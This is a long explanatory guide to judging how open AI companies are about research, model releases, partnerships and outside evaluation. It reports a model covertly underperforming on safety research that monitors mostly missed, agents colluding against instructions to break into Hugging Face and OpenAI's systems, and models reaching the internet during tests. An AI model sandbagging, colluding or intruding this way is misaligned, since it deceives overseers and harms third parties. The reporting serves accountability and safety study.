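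OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever believed that openness helps a laboratory to recruit. If so, DeepMind's publication restrictions should make it harder for DeepMind to hire and keep staff. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks technical workers, found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder thinks the restrictions may have contributed, but staff also mentioned large pay offers, low morale and the chance of shares in companies about to go public. Of those who left in the past year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Neither company published many papers in Strauss and colleagues' count, so freedom to publish was probably not the main attraction.

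Staff are often the only people who can tell outsiders about unpublished research, and some at DeepMind say they cannot speak freely. In November, InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026) relayed a Washington Post report about a contract clause that forbids disparaging the company. Most of the London staff had signed it, and some said it stopped them from telling the public about the risks of AI. It was unclear whether Google could enforce the clause. Google said that it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new hires, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Researchers still wanted Google to change the old contracts. While those contracts remain in force, a lack of complaints from current staff is poor evidence that DeepMind publishes freely.

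### When withholding can be responsible

Some research could help people do serious harm, and a careful company might reasonably withhold it. OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 charter that it was "publishing most of our AI research" but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. The charter did not mention competition as a reason to publish less.

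Part of this can be checked. If a company publishes less because of safety concerns, it should publish as much safety research as before, or more, while publishing less of its other work. In Strauss and colleagues' data, 16% of company papers were about safety or reliability, compared with 12% of university papers. That fits the charter's prediction, but the company figure is an average for five companies over five years, so it cannot show whether OpenAI followed the charter.

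OpenAI first put the idea into practice with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It published a paper on the method and released a version about a twelfth of the full size. It withheld the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared people would use them to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. OpenAI promised to discuss the policy again in six months. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how four outside research groups studied the possible harms in the meantime.

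Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger to attract attention. The delay was also of limited use, because two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own copy of the full-size model in August. It is still unclear whether misuse was rare because OpenAI had been careful or because GPT-2 was not very dangerous. Still, OpenAI named the harm it feared, published the method, set a date for a review and eventually released the model, so outsiders could judge each step.

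In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023, OpenAI declined to describe the model's size, training data or training method, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. Vincent (2023) reported in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* that Sutskever said competition was the more important reason at the time.

### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

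Companies seldom explain themselves as plainly as Sutskever did, but their behaviour can give clues.

**What is the company withholding?** Many people could use instructions for a cyberattack to do harm, whereas the length of a training run is mainly useful to competitors. A company might still fear that some competitors will use that information to build a similar model without safeguards.

A company that keeps research private to prevent misuse can still show it to governments and outside evaluators. It can also warn rivals whose models have the same flaw, whereas a company worried about competition will not want to tell its rivals anything.

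A company that withholds research for safety reasons should say what would allow it to publish, such as fixing a flaw or finishing a study of possible harms. If it withholds the research only for as long as it leads its competitors, the reason is probably commercial.

**Does the company give up anything itself?** If a company says a technique is too dangerous to describe but sells a product that gives everyone the same ability, its explanation is hard to believe. The explanation is more believable if the company also keeps the product off the market.

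By these tests, DeepMind's reported rules look mainly commercial. The staff who described them said they were meant to protect the company's lead, and the embargo applied to papers of strategic value. The motive for making it harder to publish papers about product weaknesses is less clear. Security researchers often give a company time to repair a flaw before describing it publicly, and six months might be reasonable for that. If DeepMind published such papers after fixing the flaws, that would support a security explanation, whereas never publishing them would look more like protecting its reputation.

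### Publishing triumphs and publishing bad news

OpenAI published some of its results quickly in October 2026. On 18 October, its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI released the proof eight days later and described the work in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). It also supplied a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians did not have to rely on the company's assurance that the proof was correct.

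On the same day, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But it also complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026).

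Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not that a paper credits earlier work. Credit matters to the people who did that work. It also matters to anyone judging OpenAI's models, because readers who don't know what humans had already done may overestimate what the AI added. Anyone checking a company's publications should therefore ask specialists whether the company cites earlier work fairly.

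OpenAI's mathematical results also show why an assessor should count publications by topic. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports that OpenAI had released hundreds of AI-generated results on 6 October. That is several times the 64 generative AI papers that Strauss and colleagues credited to the company over more than five years. Counting them all together would make OpenAI look more open than ever, even though a proof about waves is excellent advertising for its models and reveals almost nothing about how it trains them.

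Publishing bad news is better evidence of openness. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI described it as research to make AI more capable. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the problem, and the company did not find the exact cause.

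A company that routinely withheld embarrassing findings would be unlikely to publish this one, which reflected badly on both its model and its monitoring. But outsiders can't tell how many others OpenAI has withheld. It might publish a few to earn a reputation for honesty, or because it expects others to discover the same problems. A company could reduce this doubt by announcing its tests before running them, so that outsiders would notice if the results never appeared.

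## Checking how open a released model is

Companies call a model "open" when they have released anything from its weights alone to everything they used to train it. To check such a claim, an assessor lists the parts of the release, reads the licence on each and compares these findings with the company's wording.

### What each part lets outsiders do

| Part | What outsiders can do with it | What they still can't do |
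|---|---|---|
| Weights, with code to run them | Run, test and alter the model | Learn what data the developer used |
| Training code | See and reuse the training method | Repeat the training without the data |
| Training data | Search it for private records, copyrighted works or test questions | Repeat the training without the code and enough computing power |
| Description of the data | Learn where the data came from and look for likely biases | Confirm that the description is accurate |
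| Evaluation code and test data | Repeat the developer's tests | Find out which tests the developer left out |
| Documentation | Learn the model's intended uses and known faults | Verify the developer's account |

For most users, the weights are the most useful part of a release. With suitable hardware, they can run the model privately and train it further for a new task without the original training code. People have derived thousands of models from Meta's Llama, according to slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that promotes good management of open-source software.

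Nobody can work out the full list of training documents from a model's weights. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reproduce a passage, which suggests that the passage was in its training data, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it wasn't. Someone who wants to know whether a model was trained on medical records or pirated books needs the data, or a description they have reason to trust.

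Evaluation code matters because a company may test a different model from the one it releases. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta admitted using specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its published scores, while the public version did worse. Outsiders who have both the weights and the evaluation code can test the released model themselves and compare its scores with the published ones.

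### Inspecting the release

1. Record the exact model, version and date, and save copies of its pages. Models in one family can have different licences.
2. List every file and link, and match them to the parts in the table.
3. Read the full licence for each part. Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard open-source licences that allow almost any use, whereas a licence the company wrote itself may contain restrictions.
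4. If the developer built the model from someone else's, check the original licence too.
5. Run the model and repeat at least one published test.
6. Record each missing part as "not released", along with any reason the company gives.

Released models often have licensing problems. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that about 65% of models and 72% of datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had no licence. People who download these have no clear permission to reuse them. Some people also alter a model that has a restrictive licence and release the result under Apache 2.0, which they have no right to do.

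Even a standard open-source licence may not suit a model's weights, because these licences cover software and weights are data. White and colleagues call the legal position untested. They prefer a licence designed for data but also accept Apache 2.0 and MIT.

### Three ways of judging

The Model Openness Framework divides a release into 17 parts, two of them optional, and sorts releases into three classes:

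- **Class III, Open Model**, requires the model's architecture and final weights, a technical report, test results, a model card and a similar card describing the data.
- **Class II, Open Tooling**, adds the code for training, running and testing the model, the test data and any supporting software.
- **Class I, Open Science**, adds a research paper, the training data, the code that prepared it and copies of the weights from intermediate stages of training.

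Every required part needs an open licence except the training data, which can have any licence or none. A model whose weights carry restrictions on use gets no class, whatever else the developer releases. Developers classify their own models, though users can dispute the result, so a class badge is only the company's claim until someone else checks it.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a pass-or-fail test for AI. Version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, released in October 2024, requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must therefore provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". As part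 of this information, the developer must describe all the training data, including any it can't share, and say where to get whatever is public or for sale.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) does not certify models, but volunteers tested its definition of open source AI on existing models while OSI was drafting it. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists the results. OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and Google's T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

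Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described six levels of access:

1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system.
2. Staged: the developer releases it gradually, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.
3. Hosted: people use it through the developer's website or app.
4. API: outside programs can send it requests, and developers may allow some customisation.
5. Downloadable: people can get the weights, but the developer withholds other parts.
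6. Fully open: every part is available to everyone.

The gradient is the only one of these methods that distinguishes between models without downloadable weights. However, it largely ignores what the licence allows.

### Does open-source AI need open data?

OSI's decision not to require all the training data is the most disputed part of its definition. OSI argues that training data is not equivalent to source code, because people who modify a model don't usually start from its data. The volunteers who helped with the definition also thought the code for training and data processing mattered more than the data.

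Developers may also withhold training data for legal reasons, because they may be allowed to train on it but not to pass it on. All Things Open, an open-source publication, gives the example of European Union (EU) copyright exceptions that permit text and data mining but not redistribution of the works. Health records raise similar problems. OSI says that requiring developers to release all their training data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

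Critics reply that the weights encode statistical patterns from the data, so the data serves as source code. According to the OSPO Alliance's slides, the Free Software Foundation would call an application trained on private medical data "nonfree", but accepts that using one could be "ethically excusable". The slides also quote the free-software advocate Bradley Kuhn, who did not yet know whether respecting users' rights requires publicly available training data and expected a reasonable answer to take at least a decade.

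OSI has a strong case on modification, as the many Llama derivatives show. But those derivatives also suggest that people can modify a model without its training code, which OSI requires. The critics have the better case on studying a model, because outsiders can't check a description of the training data without seeing the data. OSI itself says that training data is important for study.

An assessor who uses OSI's definition should also say which OSI text they applied. The definition itself requires developers to describe the data and list where to get any that is available. OSI's FAQ also requires them to share any data that can legally be reshared.

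### The same release, different verdicts

The methods gave different results for BLOOM, a language model built by more than 1,000 researchers. Solaiman rated it fully open, White and colleagues called it "source-available" because its licence restricts some uses, and OSI thought it would probably pass if its terms changed. Results could also differ for a hospital's model. If the hospital released everything except its patients' records and described those in detail, the model could meet OSI's definition but get no higher than Class II.

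The next table applies all three methods to models released between July 2024 and January 2025, using their original terms. Each model came with a technical report.

| | OLMo 2 (Ai2) | Granite 3.0 (IBM) | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek, China) | Llama 3.1 (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence on weights | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | MIT | Meta's own, with restrictions |
| Training code | Released | No complete set | Not released | Not released |
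| Training data | Released | Sources described | Not released | Not released |
| Evaluation | Code and results | Results | Results | Results |
| Solaiman's gradient | Fully open | Downloadable | Downloadable | Downloadable |
| Model Openness Framework | Probably Class I | Class III at most | Class III | No class |
| OSI definition | Probably passes | Probably fails | Fails | Fails |

*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports the Class III rating for DeepSeek-R1. The other verdicts follow from applying each method's rules to what the developer released.

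Granite, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama are at the same level on the gradient, but their licences differ in ways that may matter a great deal to a business. It can use Granite and DeepSeek-R1 for almost anything, while Llama's licence bans some uses and requires the very largest companies to ask Meta for permission. Only OLMo 2 would be much help to a researcher looking for private information in training data.

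These verdicts do not apply to newer models. By October 2026, the Chinese models Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and Qwen3.8 were among the strongest open-weight models at coding, and an assessor would have to check each model's files and licence.

### Meta's change of course

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a defence of open-source AI on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1. He argued that developers needed models they could control and adapt, that wide scrutiny would make AI safer, and that Meta could afford to share its models because it did not make its money from selling access. He said Meta was committed to open-source AI but did not promise to release every future model. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

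Its releases in 2026 went in both directions:

- In April, Meta launched Muse Spark without downloadable weights, unlike its earlier models.
- In August, it released the much smaller Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion parameters, under Apache 2.0, as Davison (2026), in *Meta launches open AI model*, reported. This licence is more permissive than Llama's.
- On 2 September, it launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would release the weights, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.
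- On 15 October, it released the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, reported that Meta had based it on August's Muse Spark 1.2.

Meta returned to releasing large models, but the weights it released in October were for an older version than the one it had launched in September. Whether and how soon it releases the weights of later versions would be a better measure of its policy than any one release.

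Muse Spark Open also has its own licence. Riley reports that developers can adapt the model or build it into their software for free. A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its gross revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. Products must carry a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label, and the licence bars military and critical infrastructure uses.

Llama 3.1 had similar rules on labels and uses, but its commercial limit applied only to companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The new limit can affect far smaller companies if they host the model. Meta now offers developers access to models through its own API, so it may want to stop hosting companies from using Meta's weights to compete with it. If so, Zuckerberg's argument about not selling access is weaker than it was in 2024.

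Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announces the weights and a model card, but no training data or training code. It promises a full evaluation report "soon", without a date. Muse Spark Open therefore counts as downloadable on Solaiman's gradient. Because of restrictions in its licence, it does not qualify for any of the three classes of the Model Openness Framework or meet OSI's definition.

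### The charge of open-washing

Smith and colleagues describe open-washing as a way to influence policymakers, regulators and customers. A charge of open-washing is hard to settle when people disagree about what "open" means, as Paris, Moon and Guo (2025) point out in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*. An assessor can make the charge more precise by asking which parts and rights the company's label implies, and whether the release includes them.

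By this test, there is a strong case that Meta overstated the openness of Llama 3.1, because Zuckerberg called it open source even though its licence restricted who could use it and for what. The case is weaker for Muse Spark Open because Meta calls it an "open-weight" model, which anyone can confirm by downloading the weights. Meta now releases its best models less consistently, but it labels its models more accurately.

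Calling a model open source may benefit a company legally as well as commercially. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, although Constantin notes that the exemption doesn't cover the most powerful models. This gives companies more reason to apply the term loosely to smaller models.

#### Openness judged by use

Many people who run open models don't mind the missing parts. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run and adapt AI models on their own computers. They analysed the conversations in more than 100 of the most discussed posts on relevant topics, selected from 52,518 posts made between March 2023 and January 2025.

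Some members, whom Lee and colleagues call purists, split into two groups. One wanted the weights, code and data, so that others could rebuild the model from scratch. The other thought the code for running a model was enough, since open-source software licences have never required developers to supply every icon or other asset.

Pragmatists judged a model by what they could do with it. Few could afford to retrain a large model, so one called the source material "economically useless" compared with the weights. Most would never reach the commercial limits in a restrictive licence. They valued privacy and control, and one member complained that unannounced changes to a company's API had broken their work. Another calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) cost $20 in electricity at home and $400 through the cheapest API.

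Lee and colleagues conclude that critics should use the term open-washing more carefully, because these users knew what was missing and found the models valuable anyway. This is good evidence that partial openness has value, but weaker support for calling such a model open source, since a regulator or an ordinary customer may not know what the company has withheld. The forum also attracts people who want to use models, and someone auditing a model for bias or stolen data would probably care more about the missing parts.

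#### Security and misuse

A company that withholds weights for safety reasons can point out that it can't take them back once people have copied them. Solaiman adds that misuse of downloadable models is hard to track and that users can weaken or remove the models' safety controls. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training before releasing it, but users can try to undo that training with further training of their own. An assessor should therefore check whether a developer tested an altered version of its model as well as the released one.

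People can also misuse models whose weights are private. Smith and colleagues argue for looking at marginal risk, the harm that openness adds beyond what people could already do with closed models and other technology. For example, if a closed model already gives everyone the same help with scams, releasing the weights of a similar model may add little risk. It could add much more if the closed model's developer is good at detecting and banning scammers.

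This argument may justify withholding weights, but a company that uses it should not also describe the model as open. The argument is less convincing for withholding a description of the training data, which is much less useful to a scammer.

#### Copyright and privacy

The legal and privacy reasons for withholding parts of a model apply to its training data rather than its weights, and the passport numbers in the CommonPool dataset show that the privacy risk is real. But a company may also cite privacy to avoid questions about copyright, so an assessor should ask which data it can't share and why.

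A company with a good reason to withhold some data can still release the rest, along with the code that prepared it and a detailed description of what is missing. OSI gives the example of a hospital using such a description to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. The hospital could then train its own version of the model without seeing anyone else's patient records.

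## Checking who a company works with and what outsiders may see

A company that says it collaborates may mean that it belongs to an industry body, writes papers with universities, shares warnings with rivals and governments, or lets outsiders test its models. These activities differ greatly in how much they reveal, but an assessor can ask the same five questions about each.

| | Membership of a body | Joint research | Information sharing | Outside evaluation |
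|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | How much of the budget comes from member companies? | Does the company fund the university authors or lend them computing power? | Do the companies fund the body that passes on warnings? | Does the evaluator accept fees or free use of models? |
| Who chooses the subject? | Can members other than companies set the agenda? | Who proposed the research? | Which events must a company report? | Who set the questions and the dates? |
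| What may outsiders see? | Anything that isn't already public? | Private data and models, or only public ones? | Full details or a summary? | Which models, records and staff? |
| Who can stop publication? | Do companies approve the body's reports? | Does a contract let the company block a paper? | Does the public ever learn of the warnings? | Can the company redact the report, and may the evaluator say so? |
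| What changed? | Did any member change what it does? | Did the company use or release the results? | Did anyone fix a flaw sooner? | Did the company act on the findings? |

### What became of the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI started with five companies in 2016. Its *Annual Report 2025* lists about 140 partners, including universities, newsrooms, charities, UN agencies and South Korea's AI Safety Institute. Thirteen joined in 2025.

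Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership in October 2020 after about a year as a member. It wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically. It also disagreed with other members about what to recommend. It wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and concluded that the Partnership's publications could never match Access Now's positions.

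The complaint about influence is more serious for anyone judging the companies, because they had promised to engage with outsiders and be accountable to them. The disagreement over bans is weaker evidence against them, since members with such different views might not agree even if the companies listened carefully. Access Now's letter is also only one member's account. Two other rights groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and Article 19, are still listed as partners, although the list doesn't show how active they are or whether anyone takes their advice.

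In 2025 the Partnership published three reports on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), set up a council of expert advisers and started a steering committee for Europe. Its board chair works at Apple, and its two new directors are Christina Colclough of the Why Not Lab and someone who works at Google DeepMind. The annual report covers events, publications and new partners in some detail but gives no example of a company changing its conduct because of the Partnership.

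The Partnership has also been documenting the impacts of foundation models, which includes finding out what organisations formally report about them. This work could produce better evidence than a membership list. For 2026, an assessor could check whether any member companies have started to publish figures on how people use a particular model or what harm it has caused, and whether they did so because of the Partnership. Joining a working group on the subject would not be enough. Some scorecards award points for membership alone, which requires little of a company and reveals almost nothing about its models.

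### Warnings between rivals

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, five days after the White House announced its first list of commitments. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Unlike the Partnership, the Forum admits only companies that develop the most capable models, and its members fund and govern it.

The Forum publishes briefs and technical reports on subjects such as testing for dangerous abilities, writing safety frameworks and using outside assessors. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.

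Outsiders can read the Forum's recommended methods and compare them with a member's system cards. They can't see the warnings members send one another, so they can't tell whether a company reported a flaw promptly or at all. Members have good reason to keep these warnings private, because a public description of an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But the Forum could publish how many warnings its members sent each year and how quickly recipients responded, since those figures wouldn't describe any flaw. Without them, outsiders know from the agreement that the companies have a channel for warnings, but can't judge how well they use it.

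### Joint research with universities and volunteers

A paper with authors from a company and a university shows that the two worked together, which a membership list cannot do. In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024) took authors' affiliations directly from 20,549 papers at two large conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023. They found 1,919 joint papers, or about 9%. The share rose from around 2018, peaked in 2020 and 2021, and then fell.

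Microsoft's Asian research laboratory had 612 joint papers and Alibaba had 544, compared with 98 for Meta and 57 for Google. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the ten companies with the most. The study leaves out NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three conferences where leading developers often publish, so it may have missed papers these two companies wrote with universities. The data end in 2023, so they don't show what companies do now.

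Academics were the first authors of about 80% of the joint papers in most years. Yamauchi and Katsurai take this as a sign that universities lead the collaborations, because the first author of an AI paper usually writes it. But the first author may be a doctoral student who worked on a question the company chose and used the company's computers. The acknowledgements and the funding contract would be better evidence of who was in charge.

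They also trained a language model to tell from an abstract whether a paper was joint. It was right 61% of the time on a balanced sample, compared with 49% for random guessing, so joint papers apparently covered much the same subjects as other papers. One might expect a bigger difference if companies were giving academics access to private data about how people use their products. But an abstract may not mention where the data came from, so an assessor would need to read the methods sections.

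Companies that release open-weight models often describe the people who use and adapt them as collaborators. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 17 developers from 14 open language model projects, which ranged from volunteer groups to large technology companies. Collaboration covered models, data, software, evaluation, computing power and community activities. Before a release, projects tended to work with a few selected partners. Many more people took part afterwards, when they could adapt the finished model or report problems.

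An assessor should therefore ask when outsiders could first take part. People who receive a finished model can't influence which data the developer used or which languages it favoured. BLOOM's contributors, by contrast, took part from the earliest stages, and a newer project called Marin shows its work to the public from the first day.

Linåker and colleagues count reusing someone else's work as open collaboration, even if the two parties never speak. By that definition, a company collaborates with everyone who adapts its model. This is reasonable for studying how open models spread, but a company that promised to "work with" people presumably meant more than letting them download its model. The seventeen interviews also can't show how common each practice is, and the developers were describing their own projects.

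### Testing without an invitation

Researchers who test a company's product without its permission can choose their own subject and publish what they like, but they may break the company's terms of use. For example, to find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, they have to ask it to. The company could suspend their accounts or sue them.

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow rules for reporting flaws responsibly. Companies would also promise not to suspend these people's accounts, and independent reviewers might decide who qualified for this second protection. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

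In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption from copyright law that might have given some protection to research on the trustworthiness of AI. It reasoned that the obstacles came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from the law against bypassing digital locks. In January 2026 HackerOne, a firm that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard promise that companies can adopt to authorise good-faith AI research. Adoption is voluntary, so researchers' protection depends on which company's systems they test.

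To check a company's policy, an assessor can read its terms and see whether:

- it promises not to sue, and not to suspend accounts either;
- it protects research on problems such as bias as well as security flaws;
- it lets researchers publish if the company doesn't fix the flaw.

A reward for reporting flaws, which the White House signatories promised, does not settle any of these points.

### Testing by agreement

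Companies give invited testers access that the public doesn't have. OpenAI signed voluntary agreements with two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company as one of the first to do so. OpenAI also uses private evaluators, and its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes their work as open-ended testing in which outside teams apply their own methods.

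The version that outsiders test matters because a developer can change a model shortly before launch. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for release. It was less definite about publication, saying that it reported their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". Anyone assessing the company's claims should look for a report by the testers themselves and compare it with the company's summary.

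AISI has also tested OpenAI models with some safeguards switched off, to measure what the models could do without them. Ordinary users could not have run that test. Deep access also carries risks. OpenAI disclosed in August 2026 that its models had reached the public internet in unintended ways during tests by AISI and by Irregular, a security contractor. AISI published its own account of its incident, so readers didn't have to rely on OpenAI's.

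#### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI-Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, OpenAI's o3 did better than one of Anthropic's models on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour fits its developer's intentions. Anthropic argued that companies should compare findings because no single team could think of every useful scenario.

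Anthropic's finding is more credible because it favoured a competitor. Rivals also know how to test models and have a commercial reason to look for faults. But each company knew the other would publish its findings too, which may have encouraged both to be polite. Both companies tested models already on sale, so neither could have warned the public before release. Neither examined how the other trained its models or ran its business.

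### METR's investigation of OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately collaborated during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit evaluator, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail, enough to answer most of the five questions.

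METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. This was hardly a gift, since METR needed the models to analyse the records. Its need to stay on good terms with AI companies, which it openly acknowledged, is a greater threat to its independence.

Both sides had a part in choosing the subject. On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents, and the next day it agreed seven questions with OpenAI. Comparing the two documents shows what METR didn't get. Six of the questions resembled ones in its proposal, such as what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement left out three topics from the proposal:

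- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern;
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances;
- how training had produced the behaviour.

METR also could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's own investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. It chose the end date because the last significant attack on Hugging Face happened then, and METR's evidence was consistent with this. But OpenAI had already disclosed that agents had communicated without permission during training since May, and that they kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR did not examine those events.

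#### What the investigators saw

Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice, once to clear up questions about the data and once to fill gaps they had pointed out. They started with about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected, and ended with about 1,300. They checked a sample of messages to confirm that the larger set covered the great majority of the relevant activity. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers.

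The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data. They also couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had closed that model to its own researchers too. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. That model had played a small part in the attack. METR warned that it made mistakes, tended to sympathise with the agents, and might have misled the investigators without their noticing.

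Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit, and even the shallowest takes weeks, so six days is short by their standard. But METR saw raw records that auditors at that level might not get.

#### What METR could publish

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms of the investigation, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public. METR quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times in its private report. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others.

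METR stated on the front page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report said so. This is a useful safeguard because readers can't see what is missing, but they know that METR could and was free to object. METR also admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

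METR and OpenAI both published their reports on 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says METR's is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37. OpenAI grouped its planned changes under security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. METR had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and had no mandate to check it, so METR's work can't confirm that those changes would prevent another attack.

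Outsiders also could not repeat METR's analysis. US Representative Greg Casar (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 2 September that it had failed to release the logs he had requested and that its response was "insufficient".

#### How independent was it?

Readers on the online forum LessWrong criticised the arrangement in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). One argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and could refuse to invite METR again. They wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US agency that investigates air accidents. Another found the restrictions surprising but noted that OpenAI had let the team return twice for more data. In the report, Greenblatt called the sharing of records and staff time an excellent precedent.

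The critics are right about OpenAI's control over the scope, which mattered more than its redactions. METR published a long and unflattering account of what the agents did, and a company trying to hide their behaviour would probably not have handed over 1,300 transcripts. But because METR could not examine the safeguards, its report is strong evidence about the agents and very weak evidence about whether OpenAI was careful. Anyone who cites it as proof that outsiders have checked OpenAI's security is claiming more than METR did.

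### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was METR's technical contact, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

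OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken clear policies. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not connect the dismissals with METR or the attack. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not publish the specific violations.

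The researchers gave their account in an open letter on 8 October and in separate posts:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to human monitors. He said he had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.
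- Wang said the reason she received was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruitment and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also denied leaking information about a new OpenAI model to the press. They wrote that company policy on working with investigators was still developing during the inquiry, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policy as it stood at the time. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied abandoning its safety commitments.

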